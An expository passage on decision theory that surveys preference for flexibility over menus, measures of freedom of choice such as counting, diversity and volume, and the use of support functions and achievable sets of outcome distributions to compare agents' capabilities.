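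Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, also use what people choose from their menus as evidence. If the traveller takes the coast train from Station B on 60% of occasions, her probability is 0.6. If she takes it on 20% of occasions, the version with the tripled utilities is correct. Choice frequencies alone do not reveal the strength of her tastes, but together with her ranking of menus they determine both the probabilities and the strengths, up to a common unit and irrelevant constants.

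To combine the two kinds of evidence, Ahn and Sarver require her expectations to match her behaviour. She must sometimes choose any option that improves a menu when added, and any option she sometimes chooses, other than to break a tie, must improve the menu. For decisions that repeat over time, *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) uses the value of future menus to identify her beliefs uniquely from behaviour, without observing choice frequencies.

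### When more options are worse

Some people pay to have fewer options. A dieter may prefer a café that sells only apples to one that also sells cake, which violates monotonicity. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer model such a person with two utility functions. One, u, is her view in advance of what she should eat, and the other, v, is the pull of temptation. A menu is worth

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

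where both maxima are over the menu. Let the apple have u = 5 and v = 0, and the cake u = 2 and v = 2. The apple alone is worth 5 and the cake alone is worth 2. Together they are worth 5 − 2 = 3. She would still choose the apple, but resisting the cake costs her 2. If the cake's v were 4, she would give in and the menu would be worth only 2.

Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with the assumption that the union of two menus always ranks between them. Dekel and colleagues consider this too restrictive. A dieter may fear a craving for sweets in some circumstances and for salty food in others, so a menu with an apple, a sweet snack and a salty snack can be worse for her than a menu with the apple and either snack alone. Their theorem handles this case by dropping monotonicity and letting the tastes she wants to guard against have negative weights. The ranking determines which tastes have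 negative weights when the menus contain lotteries, but with ordinary menus the same taste can have a positive weight in one representation and a negative weight in another.

Allowing negative weights also makes the additive formula much less informative for ordinary menus. The 0-or-1 tastes from the proof of Kreps's theorem, together with a constant, supply as many adjustable numbers as there are menus, so they can reproduce any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many menus. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, likewise obtains an additive representation while relaxing both of Kreps's substantive axioms. Evidence that a person is uncertain about her tastes therefore comes from the axioms that make the weights positive, not from being able to write her ranking of ordinary menus as a sum.

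Monotonicity does not describe the dieter's behaviour, and it is a convincing standard for reasonable choice only for someone who can ignore an unwanted option without difficulty. Dekel and colleagues mention two other reasons for wanting a shorter menu: commitment can be a strategic advantage, and long menus are harder to think through. Treating "an apple with cake on the counter" as a different outcome from "an apple" could preserve the axiom, but then the two cafés no longer offer the same apple, so the larger menu no longer contains the smaller one.

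### Tastes that nobody foresaw

Kreps later proposed his theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies. The usual theory of choice under uncertainty begins with a list of everything that might happen, which a person facing the unforeseen doesn't have. Kreps's theorem needs only a list of options. A person can value having the mountain train available even though she may not be able to name the events that would make her want the mountains. An observer can then infer a list of possible tastes from her ranking without specifying the events behind them.

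Dekel and colleagues take no side on whether she really foresees those tastes. If she does, she knows the possibilities for how much she will like each option, even if she doesn't know the events behind them, and arguably nothing important is unforeseen. Otherwise, the tastes are only a convenient description of her behaviour. The same ranking fits both interpretations. A person may also want to keep a choice open because she can't yet compare the options, without expecting her tastes to change.

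The theorem doesn't account for a taste the traveller has never imagined, such as a love of cities. V leaves that taste out even if her ranking satisfies every axiom.

Ahn and Sarver's evidence can at least reveal the omission afterwards. Suppose she would pay nothing to keep the city train on the menu but takes it on one trip in ten, because on those trips she strictly prefers it to the other options. She has overlooked a taste with a probability of 10%. The strength of that taste remains unknown, because no choice between menus reflected it. Paying for options that she never chooses would instead suggest that she values freedom of choice for its own sake.

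Ahn and Sarver acknowledge a practical weakness in this test. Once she has enjoyed a trip to the city, she will probably start to value the city train, so her ranking of menus won't stay fixed while an observer collects the data. Their model also covers only tastes that she overlooks completely. It doesn't represent someone who suspects that her list is incomplete but can't say what is missing, although a theory of unforeseen contingencies would be most useful for such a person.

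In Lu and Rommeswinkel's *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty* (2022), people value flexibility because they expect to learn something about ordinary events before they choose, not because their tastes vary independently of events. A traveller who plans to look out of the window will pay nothing for a forecast that would tell her the same thing. An observer can use her preferences over menus and information together to work out what she expects to learn. Menus of two options are enough, so the observer needs far fewer than the 1,023 menus that ten options can form. Unlike Kreps's approach, this one requires a list of possible events.

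### How much of option value is a number

Under Kreps's axioms, the value of flexibility to the person who will choose from menu A is V(A) minus the value of the best single option in A, but only the sign of this number is meaningful. In the example where longer menus are always better, the flexibility of having all three trains is worth 6 − 4 = 2 with the tied tastes and 6 − 3 = 3 with the untied ones. Adding a second train is worth as much as adding a third with the tied tastes, and twice as much with the untied ones. It is impossible to tell from her ranking of ordinary menus which tastes are right.

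Choices between lotteries can distinguish the tied tastes from the untied ones. Suppose the traveller can have either two trains for certain or a coin flip between one train and three. With the tied tastes she is indifferent, since the coin flip is worth (4 + 6) / 2 = 5, the same as two trains. With the untied tastes the coin flip is worth only (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5, so she prefers the two trains. Under the axioms of Dekel and colleagues, the size of an option value is therefore meaningful once someone has chosen a unit. It is also meaningful when we can't tell a likely taste from a strong one, because waiting at Station B is worth 2.8 whether the traveller has a 60% chance of being a coast-lover or a 20% chance with the tripled utilities.

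That 2.8 depends on several tastes and the weight on each, which we can't infer from the number alone. We can infer them from her ranking of all the lottery menus, although we can't separate a taste's probability from its strength. The weights then come from her own preferences. A planner designing a station for strangers has no such ranking, so he must choose the tastes and weights himself to use the formula.

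## Ranking sets by counting, by diversity and by volume

A planner might avoid choosing tastes and weights for strangers by asking only how much freedom of choice each station offers. The economist Amartya Sen made this question prominent in the 1980s by arguing that choice can matter even when the chosen option stays the same. In his best-known example, a fasting person and a starving person eat equally little, but only the fasting person could have chosen to eat.

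Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The process aspect concerns how a choice comes about. Foster illustrates it by imagining that a local chieftain presses a graduate, Jill, to become a teacher, or that an official chooses the career for her. The opportunity aspect concerns what she could have chosen, and this is the aspect economists have tried to measure by ranking menus.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

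In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for ranking finite menus. A ≽ B now means that A offers at least as much freedom as B. They assume the ranking is transitive, but not that it compares every pair of menus.

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
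- *Independence*: if an option is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A with that option added ≽ B with that option added.

Together they force a ranking by the number of options. The proof has four steps:

1. Swapping one option for another makes no difference. By the first axiom, {a} ∼ {b}. Add the same further options to both menus, one at a time. By independence, they remain tied.
2. Menus of equal size tie. We can turn one into the other by swapping one option at a time, and no swap changes the amount of freedom.
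3. An extra option always adds freedom. By strict monotonicity, {a, b} ≻ {a}. Adding the same further options to both preserves the order.
4. Larger menus win. If A has more options than B, choose a part of A that is the same size as B. That part ties with B by step 2, and A beats it by step 3.

The axioms therefore produce a complete order without assuming one. Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". Their theorem is close to an impossibility result, because each axiom looks plausible alone, yet together they exclude every consideration relevant to freedom except the number of options. Anyone who rejects counting has to reject at least one of the axioms.

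Foster weakens each axiom in turn to find out which one is responsible. If an extra option must only not make a menu worse, the only new ranking allowed is one in which all menus tie. If independence applies only to adding options and not to removing them, the ranking may also count up to some ceiling and ignore any further options. With a ceiling of three, the three trains at Station B tie with the five at Station C. None of these rankings takes account of how good the options are. Foster concludes that the axiom about single options is mainly responsible. He finds that axiom reasonable if the evaluator can't tell the options apart, but hard to defend if the person's preferences are available.

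### Duplicates and worthless options

Suppose Station C's slow coast trains leave every minute from 9:00 to 9:04. Under the first axiom, a station with only the 9:00 offers as much freedom as one with only the 9:01, which seems right. But a station with only the fast coast train also offers as much freedom as one with only the city train, even though the coast-lover rates the fast coast train 10 and the city train 0. Step 2 extends the problem to menus of any size. In Sen's example, a menu of three options that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful" ties with a menu of three that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal".

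Strict monotonicity fails both tests because it implies that adding a 9:01 train to a station that already has a 9:00 train increases freedom, and that adding a train nobody would board does too.

Under independence, it makes no difference whether an added option nearly duplicates one already there. Suppose a station with only the mountain train ties with a station with only the 9:00 coast train. If both gain the 9:01 coast train, independence requires them to remain tied, although the first now serves two destinations and the second serves only one. Independence also conflicts with judging a menu by its best option. The coast-lover prefers a station with the slow coast train to one with the city train. If both gain the fast coast train, she will take it from either station and no longer cares which she is at, but independence requires her to keep her earlier preference.

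Foster considers combining quantity with quality by averaging the number of options in a menu with a quality score for its best option. A menu of three options with a best score of 7 averages 5, and a menu of four with a best score of 5 averages 4.5. If both menus gain an option that scores 8, their averages become 6 and 6.5, which reverses their order. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows more generally that supplementing a freedom ranking with a person's preferences produces a transitive ranking only if those preferences already respect the freedom ranking.

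Foster's own approach uses a list of preferences that the person might turn out to have, and counts the outcomes that each menu covers. A menu covers an outcome if, under every preference on the list, something in the menu is at least as good as that outcome. If the list contains the coast-lover's and the mountain-lover's preferences, Station A covers three of the four outcomes (both coast trains and the city), Station B covers three (all except the fast coast train), and Station C covers two (the slow coast train and the city). The duplicates at C no longer raise its count. If the list has only one preference, this count ranks menus by their best option. If it includes every possible preference, the count equals Pattanaik and Xu's.

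The result still depends on which outcomes the planner lists. Suppose he adds a mountain bus, which the mountain-lover rates 8 and the coast-lover rates 1. No station offers it, but B's mountain train covers it and nothing at A does. B now beats A four to three.

### Measuring diversity

Other economists ranked menus using the similarity of the options rather than preferences. In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed dividing a menu into as few groups as possible, with every option in a group similar to every other, and then counting the groups. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) sets out the axioms behind this rule. Under one axiom, adding an option to a group of similar options increases diversity only if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them.

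The ranking depends heavily on what counts as similar. If all trains to the coast are similar, C has one group and B has three. If two coast trains are similar only when they leave at most a minute apart, C needs three groups, for example {9:00, 9:01}, {9:02, 9:03} and {9:04}, and ties with B. The rule also ignores degrees of similarity, so two slightly dissimilar options count as just as diverse as two that have almost nothing in common.

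Bossert and colleagues also describe a rule that uses numerical distances. It removes the option whose nearest neighbour is closest, records the distance between the two, and repeats this until one option is left. If options tie, it compares their next-nearest distances. The menu's diversity is the sum of the recorded distances. Suppose trains to different destinations are 10 apart and any two slow coast trains are 1 apart. Station B then scores 10 + 10 = 20, and C scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Near-duplicates count for less than they do under simple counting, but enough of them can still outweigh a choice of different destinations. With 22 coast trains, C would score 21 and overtake B.

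Klemisch-Ahlert suggested in 1993 that the range of a menu should matter. If options are points placed according to their characteristics, the range can be the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Duplicates then add almost nothing to the range, but neither do other options between the extremes. A station with coast trains at 9:00 and 17:00 has the same range of departure times as one with a train every hour between them. A train at 3:00 would extend the range even if nobody wanted to take it.

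In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Nehring and Puppe give weights to attributes, which are features that some options share, such as going to the coast. The diversity of a menu is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. If each destination has a weight of 4 and speed has a weight of 2, Station A scores 6, B scores 12 and C scores 4. Adding more slow trains to the coast never raises C's score. But the evaluator must choose the attributes and their weights. If he gives weight to each departure time, the extra trains count again, which would be sensible only for travellers with tight connections.

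The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposed *expected compromise* in 2010. For an option drawn at random from all the possible ones, the compromise is its distance from the most similar option on the menu. A menu offers more freedom if its average compromise is smaller. Suppose the distances are the same as before and the draw is equally likely to select any of C's five trains, the mountain train or the city train. Station B has the 9:00 coast train, the mountain train and the city train, so its average compromise is 4/7, or about 0.6. Station C's is 20/7, or about 2.9.

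Here duplicates can distort the result by changing the draw. If there were 22 coast trains, all running from C, the draw would select the coast so often that C would have the smaller average. If each destination had a one-third chance instead, B would win however many coast trains there were. Gustafsson also developed a version that accounts for the options' value, since a compromise on a worthless option may not matter.

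The difficulties are not limited to these rules. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, looked for a ranking that responds to diversity without using preferences. He found that much depends on how one measures the distance between an option and a set. Each of the several proposals he examined led to an impossibility result.

### Counting only the options that matter

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option *essential* to a menu if removing it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. One interpretation is that an option is essential if at least one reasonable preference ranks it best in the menu. To compare two menus, they combine them, identify the essential options in the combined menu, and count how many of these each original menu contains.

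If every option is always essential, this is Pattanaik and Xu's count. If only one option is ever essential, it ranks menus by their best option. Between these extremes the rule can go round in a circle. Suppose all reasonable coast-lovers prefer the fast train to any slow one, but disagree about which slow departure is best. Other reasonable travellers prefer the mountains or the city. Now compare three menus:

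- Three slow coast trains beat {mountains, city} by three to two, since all five are essential.
- {mountains, city} beats the fast coast train by two to one, since all three are essential.
- The fast coast train beats the three slow ones by one to nil, since nobody would take a slow train if the fast one were available.

Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if the essential options are always the top ones in a single ranking, with ties allowed. The rule then counts how many of the joint winners each menu contains. This loses most of the benefit of considering several preferences, though they point out that the single ranking need not be the person's own. They say their results have an "impossibility flavor".

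The rule also does not account for similarity between options. If each of C's five departures is some traveller's favourite, all five count in full. Puppe and Xu trace this to the innocuous-sounding axiom that non-essential options should not affect how two menus compare.

### Volume

Counting doesn't help to compare most continuous sets. Someone with £12 to spend on bread at £1 a loaf and books at £2 each, who can buy fractions of either, can afford any combination in a triangle that reaches 12 loaves on one axis and 6 books on the other. That triangle contains infinitely many points, and so does the larger triangle of someone with £24. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) found, in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, that different axioms for ranking such sets lead to different types of formula.

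Xu derived a ranking of budget sets by volume in 2004. With two goods the volume is an area, which for the £12 budget is ½ × 12 × 6 = 36. In general, if income is m and the n goods have prices p₁, …, pₙ, the volume is

m^n / (n! p₁p₂…pₙ)

Doubling income multiplies the volume of a budget set over n goods by 2^n, and raising any price reduces the volume. Counting books in pairs would halve every area without changing the ranking, but some other changes of coordinates would change it.

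In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) object to the symmetry of this ranking. Swapping the prices of bread and books leaves the area at 36, but it makes someone who eats a lot and reads little worse off.

They consider more general sets, whose points represent possible lives scored on dimensions such as nourishment and mobility, where a higher score is always better. They measure the region that a set dominates, which contains every point that is no higher on any dimension than some achievable point. Adding a dominated option therefore doesn't change the measure. In their example, the option of going to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can already walk there on two.

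Some undominated options also add nothing to the volume. If the only achievable point is (1, 1), the dominated region is a square of area 1. Including (2, 0) adds only a line, which has no area, even though (2, 0) is better than (1, 1) on the first dimension.

Wulf Gaertner and Xu developed a different family of rules around a reference point, such as a poverty threshold. In the version that Fayard and colleagues adapt, a set that doesn't reach the threshold scores minus the distance from the threshold to the nearest point below it that the set covers. If the set does reach the threshold, its score is the greatest distance one can move from the threshold in every upward direction without leaving the dominated region. For example, if the threshold is (2, 2) and the only achievable point is (10, 3), the score is 1, because the second dimension leaves room for only one more unit. The score would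 still be 1 if the point were (100, 3), so a large improvement in one dimension can leave the score unchanged.

### The compromise measure

Fayard and colleagues want every substantial expansion of a set to raise its score, while allowing people to value the dimensions differently. Let A^D be the region that a set A dominates, and let v(a) be the value that a person gives to a point a. Their score is

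Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

where the integral is over all points a in A^D. The *sensitivity function* φ determines how much a point of a given value contributes to her freedom. If φ is constant, the score is proportional to volume. If φ rises steeply, the best points dominate the total, which suits someone who values freedom mainly for what it lets her obtain.

Take three sets on two dimensions, and let v be the sum of the two coordinates:

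- A contains only (10, 3).
- B contains the eight points (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 6) and so on to (8, 1).
- C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5).

The region that A dominates is a rectangle of area 30. The average of v over this rectangle is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so with φ = v the score is 30 × 6.5 = 195. The other scores come from dividing the regions for B and C into rectangles in the same way:

| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
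|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (φ = 1) | 30 | 36 | 35 | B |
| φ = √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | B |
| φ = v | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
| φ = v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |
| Value of the best point | 13 | 9 | 12 | A |
| Value below which every point is covered | 3 | 8 | 5 | B |

The measure is meant to be a compromise between the two extremes in the last two rows. At one extreme, a person cares only about the best life she can attain. At the other, she considers herself free to reach a level of value only if she can reach it in every possible way.

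Each of the three sets comes first under some choice of φ, with the sets and the value function unchanged. The measure is therefore only as informative as the evidence for φ, and Fayard and colleagues leave eliciting φ from people to future work. Computation is also an obstacle, because their general method needs a separate integral for every non-empty combination of undominated options. For 20 such options that is over a million integrals, although 20 are enough when there are two dimensions.

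The measure also departs from Sen's starting point. Someone whose only achievable point is (8, 8) has no choice, but her set scores 512 with φ = v, compared with 204 for the eight points of B. Most people would prefer the single point, because it is at least as good as each of the eight on both dimensions. But the score reflects how good a life she can attain, and calling that freedom of choice is questionable.

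### The tastes behind a count or a volume

Counting and volume appear to avoid assumptions about tastes. Yet both follow from Kreps's formula, with a weight μ(s) on each taste:

V(A) = Σ μ(s) max u_s(x)

Suppose there is exactly one taste for each possible option y. This taste gives utility 1 to y and 0 to everything else. The maximum of u_y over menu A is then 1 if A contains y, and 0 if it doesn't. The formula becomes

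V(A) = Σ μ(y)

where the sum is over the options in A. If every taste has weight 1, V(A) is the number of options.

For a continuous set, the sum becomes an integral of μ(y) over A. If μ is constant, the integral is proportional to the volume of A. If the weights add up to 1 over the whole capability space, V(A) is the probability that an agent could achieve a goal drawn at random from that space.

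These are extreme tastes. A traveller whose sole goal is the 9:02 train gets nothing from the 9:01, and would be just as happy with a train to the city. Station C beats B on a count because the formula includes five such travellers for the coast and only one each for the mountains and the city. A planner who counts trains ranks the stations as if he believed travellers had these tastes in these proportions.

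A ranking by counting doesn't prove that anyone has these tastes, since the tied and untied tastes for three trains also produce it. Foster notes that the same ranking arises if all preference orderings are equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it matches or beats.

Several of the other measures use the same formula with less extreme tastes:

| Measure | What each taste wants | Weight on the taste |
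|---|---|---|
| Nehring and Puppe's attributes | Any option with a given attribute | The attribute's weight |
| Gustafsson's expected compromise | An option as close as possible to a given ideal | The chance of drawing that ideal |
| Xu's volume | An option at least as good as a given point on every dimension | Equal for all points |
| Fayard and colleagues' compromise measure | An option at least as good as a given point on every dimension | φ(v) at that point |

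For the compromise measure, for example, let the taste for point y give utility 1 to every option at least as high as y on all dimensions, and 0 to the rest. The best option in A has utility 1 under this taste exactly when y lies in A^D. Weighting the best option's utility under each taste by φ(v(y)) and adding up the results therefore gives Φ(A).

Some rules give rankings that no list of tastes can reproduce. This is true of Puppe and Xu's rule, at least when it produces a cycle, because the formula based on tastes gives every menu a number and ranking by numbers can't produce a cycle. The same can be true of the rule that counts groups of similar options. Suppose again that trains are similar if they leave at most a minute apart. Adding the 9:00 to a menu with only the 9:01 still leaves one group, but adding it to a menu with the 9:01 and the 9:02 increases the number of groups from one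 to two. This violates Kreps's redundancy axiom, so no list of tastes with positive weights can reproduce the ranking.

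## What one number can record about a set of achievable outcomes

Roy Fox describes an agent by the set of probability distributions over histories that it can achieve, without using utilities. A score for that set, such as its volume, would measure what the agent can do, regardless of what anyone wants from it.

Suppose there are only three possible histories, a, b and c. Agent 1 can bring about a or b for certain, or randomise between them with any odds, but can never bring about c. Agent 2 has a little influence over all three. Its choice takes effect one time in ten, and otherwise a random draw picks one of the three histories with equal chances. Agent 2 can therefore produce any distribution that gives each history a probability of at least 0.3.

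The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and one outcome has probability 1 at each corner. Agent 1's achievable set is the side that joins a and b. Agent 2's is a small triangle in the middle, with corners (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

### Free choice, mixing and limits

*Free choice* means that the set includes everything the agent could do, however unlikely. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* reports that, under this definition, limits on information, computation, memory or training may restrict which policies are feasible. A robot with strong arms and a poor planner therefore has a smaller set than the same robot with a good planner.

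*Mixing* means that the agent can toss a coin before it starts and then follow the policy the coin selects, which requires remembering the result. For example, an agent might go left or right twice and see the same thing both times. If it remembers the toss, it can go left twice with probability 1/2 and right twice with probability 1/2. If it forgets, it has to randomise separately at each step, and no choice of probabilities produces that distribution. Its set of achievable outcomes then contains "left twice" and "right twice" but not the even mixture of them, so the set isn't convex.

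An agent may need to mix strategies to meet a task's constraints. Agent 1 can easily reach either a or b alone, but without randomising it could not give each a probability of at least 0.4. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves, for one class of decision processes, that a mixture of J + 1 strategies can solve a problem with J constraints.

In some environments, the agent doesn't need a coin. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) studies processes in which no single state has a positive probability. In these processes, the agent can use the randomness of its surroundings as a coin, and the expected results of its deterministic policies already form a convex set.

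The assumption about *limits* can add outcomes that the agent can approach but not reach. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* measures the distance between two infinite histories by how early they first differ, so histories that differ only in the far future are close together. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but can wait as long as it likes. By waiting longer, it can get arbitrarily close to never pressing the button, so the closed set includes never pressing it. If an agent has finitely many policies and can mix them, its set is already closed.

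### The support function

For an achievable set K and a utility function u, the *support function* is

h_K(u) = max Σ p(x)u(x)

where the sum is over outcomes x and the maximum is over the distributions p in K. It gives the highest expected utility the agent could attain if it pursued u. For the two agents,

h₁(u) = max{u(a), u(b)}

h₂(u) = 0.3[u(a) + u(b) + u(c)] + 0.1 max{u(a), u(b), u(c)}

If u is 1 for outcome a and 0 otherwise, these values are 1 and 0.4, which are the agents' highest chances of bringing about a.

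The utility function here is only a test, and no one, including the agent, needs to have it. Let u be 1 for every history that contains some disaster and 0 for the rest. Then h_K(u) is the highest probability of disaster that the agent could cause, and a safety requirement can cap this probability.

The support function is an example of the Legendre–Fenchel transform. Willerton (2014), in *Enrichment and the Legendre–Fenchel Transform I*, introduces the transform as a duality between convex functions on a vector space and convex functions on its dual space. It turns a function f of probabilities into a function of utilities:

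f*(u) = sup [Σ p(x)u(x) − f(p)]

where "sup" means the maximum, or the least upper bound if there is no maximum. Let f(p) be 0 if p is in K and infinite if it isn't. Distributions outside K then drop out of the comparison, and f*(u) is h_K(u). Applying the transform again gives back f, and therefore K. The utilities in this construction come from the set of distributions, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived theirs from preferences.

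De Lara uses the same mathematics with the roles exchanged, so his sets contain vectors of utilities and he uses beliefs to evaluate them. At Station B, the slow coast train has utilities (9, 2) for the coast-lover and the mountain-lover, the mountain train has (2, 9) and the city train has (0, 1). If the traveller is believed to be a coast-lover with probability 0.6, the support function of these three vectors is 6.2, which is the value of her best commitment.

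### Cutting away what the agent cannot do

If K is closed and convex, its support function determines it exactly. To see why, start with all possible distributions and cut away those that the support function rules out:

1. Choose a utility function u. Everything in K has an expected utility of at most h_K(u), so discard every distribution with a higher one. With three outcomes this is a cut along a straight line, and with more outcomes it is a cut along a flat surface. What lies on the side that remains is called a half-space.
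2. Repeat this for every utility function. No cut removes anything in K, because K's distributions never exceed K's own maximum.
3. Some cut removes each distribution outside K. Let q be outside K, let p* be the point of K nearest to q, and let u(x) = q(x) − p*(x). No point of K has a higher expected utility under u than p* has. If one did, a short move from p* towards it would stay inside K and end up closer to q, which is impossible. But q does have a higher expected utility than p*, by the square of the distance between them, so the cut for u removes q.

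Step 3 needs K to be closed, so that a nearest point exists, and convex, so that the short move stays inside K. If K has a dent, the cuts do not remove the points in the dent. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it never exceeds the best of them. An agent that can only choose a or b with certainty therefore has the same support function as Agent 1, which can also randomise between them. The two agents have the same maximum expected utility for every utility function, even though only Agent 1 can give both a and b a probability of at least 0.4.

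Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the cut, so the scale and zero point are as arbitrary for these tests as they are for von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities.

Suppose an evaluator wants to find Agent 2's set. She first measures the highest probability with which it can bring about each outcome, and gets 0.4 for all three. These three upper limits leave a triangle with four times the area of the true set. It still contains (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which Agent 2 can't produce. She then measures how well the agent can avoid each outcome. Its highest chance of avoiding a is 0.7, so it can never push the probability of a below 0.3, and the same holds for b and c. Adding these three lower limits leaves exactly Agent 2's set.

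### How many tests it takes

The evaluator needed only three tests because she happened to choose the right ones. When the agent's environment is finite and its transition structure is known, the achievable set has finitely many flat faces, and one well-chosen test per face is enough. An evaluator who doesn't know where the faces are may need many more tests.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint about language models, bounds the number of tests needed to locate a set in a related problem. An agent faces one of n situations and picks one of k actions. A decision rule gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent's capability is the set of rules it can carry out within a fixed budget, such as time or computation. With 10 situations and 3 actions, the set lies in a 20-dimensional space, and Liu's upper bound on the number of tests needed to locate it to within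 a distance of 0.04 is about 10⁵⁴. This bound may be pessimistic, but Liu also proves a worst-case lower bound, which in this example grows by a factor of about 700 each time the permitted error halves.

Liu shows for two actions that if the situations vary continuously, so that none has a positive probability, no finite number of tests guarantees a smaller worst-case error than guessing even odds in every situation.

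An evaluator can also bound the set from the inside. If she has seen Agent 2 produce its three corner distributions, she knows it can produce every mixture of them. The true set therefore contains these mixtures and lies within the region her cuts have left. After only the three tests of how well Agent 2 can bring outcomes about, she can say that its highest chance of avoiding c is between 0.7 (from the mixtures) and 0.8 (from the cuts). Liu proves that such predictions for untested tasks are accurate when the gap between the inner and outer sets is small.

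Restricting the utilities also helps. If each history's utility is a sum of rewards for the states it passes through, an evaluator needs to know only how often each state is visited, not the order of events. *Proto Successor Measure* represents all of an agent's possible behaviours by these visit frequencies, which it writes as combinations of a single basis set. Similarly, a paper on the MATS site proves that if agents learn the value of actions under a rich enough set of reward functions, they implicitly encode a unique and accurate model of their environment.

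### One utility function or several

Someone who knows the right utility function needs only one value of the support function to evaluate each agent's set. If she wants b, Agent 1 scores 1 and Agent 2 scores 0.4. If she wants c, Agent 1 scores 0 and Agent 2 scores 0.4.

If she is uncertain what she will want, she can average the support function over the possible utility functions, weighted by her probabilities. Dekel and colleagues use this formula for menus of lotteries, and here the achievable set is the menu. The formula assumes that the agent learns the right utility function before it chooses a policy. If the agent must choose first, the set's value is the support function evaluated at the average utility function.

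The difference between these two values is the value of flexibility. Suppose a and b are equally likely to be the goal. Agent 1 is certain to succeed if it learns the goal first and succeeds half the time otherwise, so its flexibility is worth 0.5. Agent 2 succeeds with probability 0.4 if it learns the goal first and 0.35 otherwise, so its flexibility is worth 0.05.

### Ranking agents by inclusion

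An agent is at least as capable as another if it can do everything the other can, and this comparison needs no utilities or weights. K lies inside L exactly when their support functions satisfy h_K(u) ≤ h_L(u) for every u. If K lies inside L, the maximum over L is taken over every point of K and possibly others, so it is at least as large as the maximum over K. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every u, each half-space that bounds L also contains K, so K lies inside the intersection of these half-spaces, which is L.

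Liu applies this to upgrades. A new system does at least as well as the old one on every task with bounded losses if, on the same budget, it can still carry out all of the old system's decision rules or come arbitrarily close to them by mixing its own. If it can't, it does strictly worse on some such task.

Better information does not guarantee this. In Liu's example, the task is to report whether two coin flips match. The old system sees only the first flip and always answers "match", so it is right half the time. The new system sees both flips and could in principle always be right. But the only rule it can carry out on the given budget gives the wrong answer every time. The example is contrived, but it shows why a comparison of achievable sets has to specify a budget.

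Inclusion leaves many pairs of sets unranked. For example, if Agent 1 can guarantee a but can't give c a positive probability, and Agent 2 can give c a positive probability but can't guarantee a, then neither agent's set contains the other's.

This shows that no single number reproduces the ranking. Suppose a score f did, so that f(K) ≤ f(L) exactly when K lies inside L. For any two real numbers, one is at most as large as the other, so the set of either Agent 1 or Agent 2 would have to lie inside the other's, and neither does.

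A single number can hold all the information about a set of achievable outcomes. The values of the support function at a suitable infinite list of utility functions determine the set, and one can interleave the digits of all these values into one decimal. But the order of these decimals would not rank agents by capability, since a larger decimal would not mean a more capable agent.

Many scores are consistent with inclusion, meaning that a set never scores lower than a set it contains. Examples are area, the highest achievable chance of a, and any average of the support function with non-negative weights. Some of these can stay the same when a set expands. For example, Agent 1 and an agent that can produce only a both have an area of 0.

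One number is enough to rank achievable sets when they are nested. If an agent's budget grows and the agent need not spend all of it, its achievable set never shrinks. Any score that rises whenever the set expands then ranks the agent's successive sets correctly.

### Area against average success

Agent 2's triangle has sides a tenth as long as those of the full triangle, so it has 1% of the area. Agent 1's set is a line and has no area. The order reverses if the score is the average chance of success over the three goals:

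| Score | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with goal a | 1 | 0.4 |
| Success with goal b | 1 | 0.4 |
| Success with goal c | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average success | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Share of the triangle's area | 0% | 1% |

The average depends on the weights. If a and b have equal weight and c's weight is more than 0.6, Agent 2 has the higher average.

Part of each average is also unrelated to having options. An agent that can produce only one distribution averages 1/3, whatever the distribution is, because its chances of a, b and c add up to 1. Subtracting 1/3 from each average gives the value of learning the goal before acting, which is about 0.33 for Agent 1 and 0.07 for Agent 2.

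### Mean width

One can average over all utility functions instead of three goals. Adding a constant to a utility function or rescaling it does not change the cut, so we can require each function's utilities to add up to 0 and their squares to add up to 1. With three outcomes, these functions correspond to the directions in the plane of the triangle, and the average gives every direction equal weight.

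The *width* of K in direction u is h_K(u) + h_K(−u). This is the distance between two parallel lines that just enclose the set, and also the difference between the best and worst expected utility the agent could bring about under u. *Mean width* is the average width over all directions. Since u and −u get equal weight, it is twice the average of the support function.

For a flat convex shape, mean width equals the perimeter divided by π. A line segment counts as a very thin shape, so its perimeter is twice its length. Measured in side lengths of the full triangle, the perimeter is 3 for the full triangle, 2 for Agent 1's set and 0.3 for Agent 2's. Agent 1's set therefore has 67% of the full triangle's mean width, and Agent 2's has 10%.

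Half the mean width is an option value. Under the even spread, every utility function has the same weight as its opposite, so the average utility of each outcome is 0. An agent that had to choose its policy before learning u would expect a utility of 0 from any policy, so everything it gains by learning u first is the value of flexibility.

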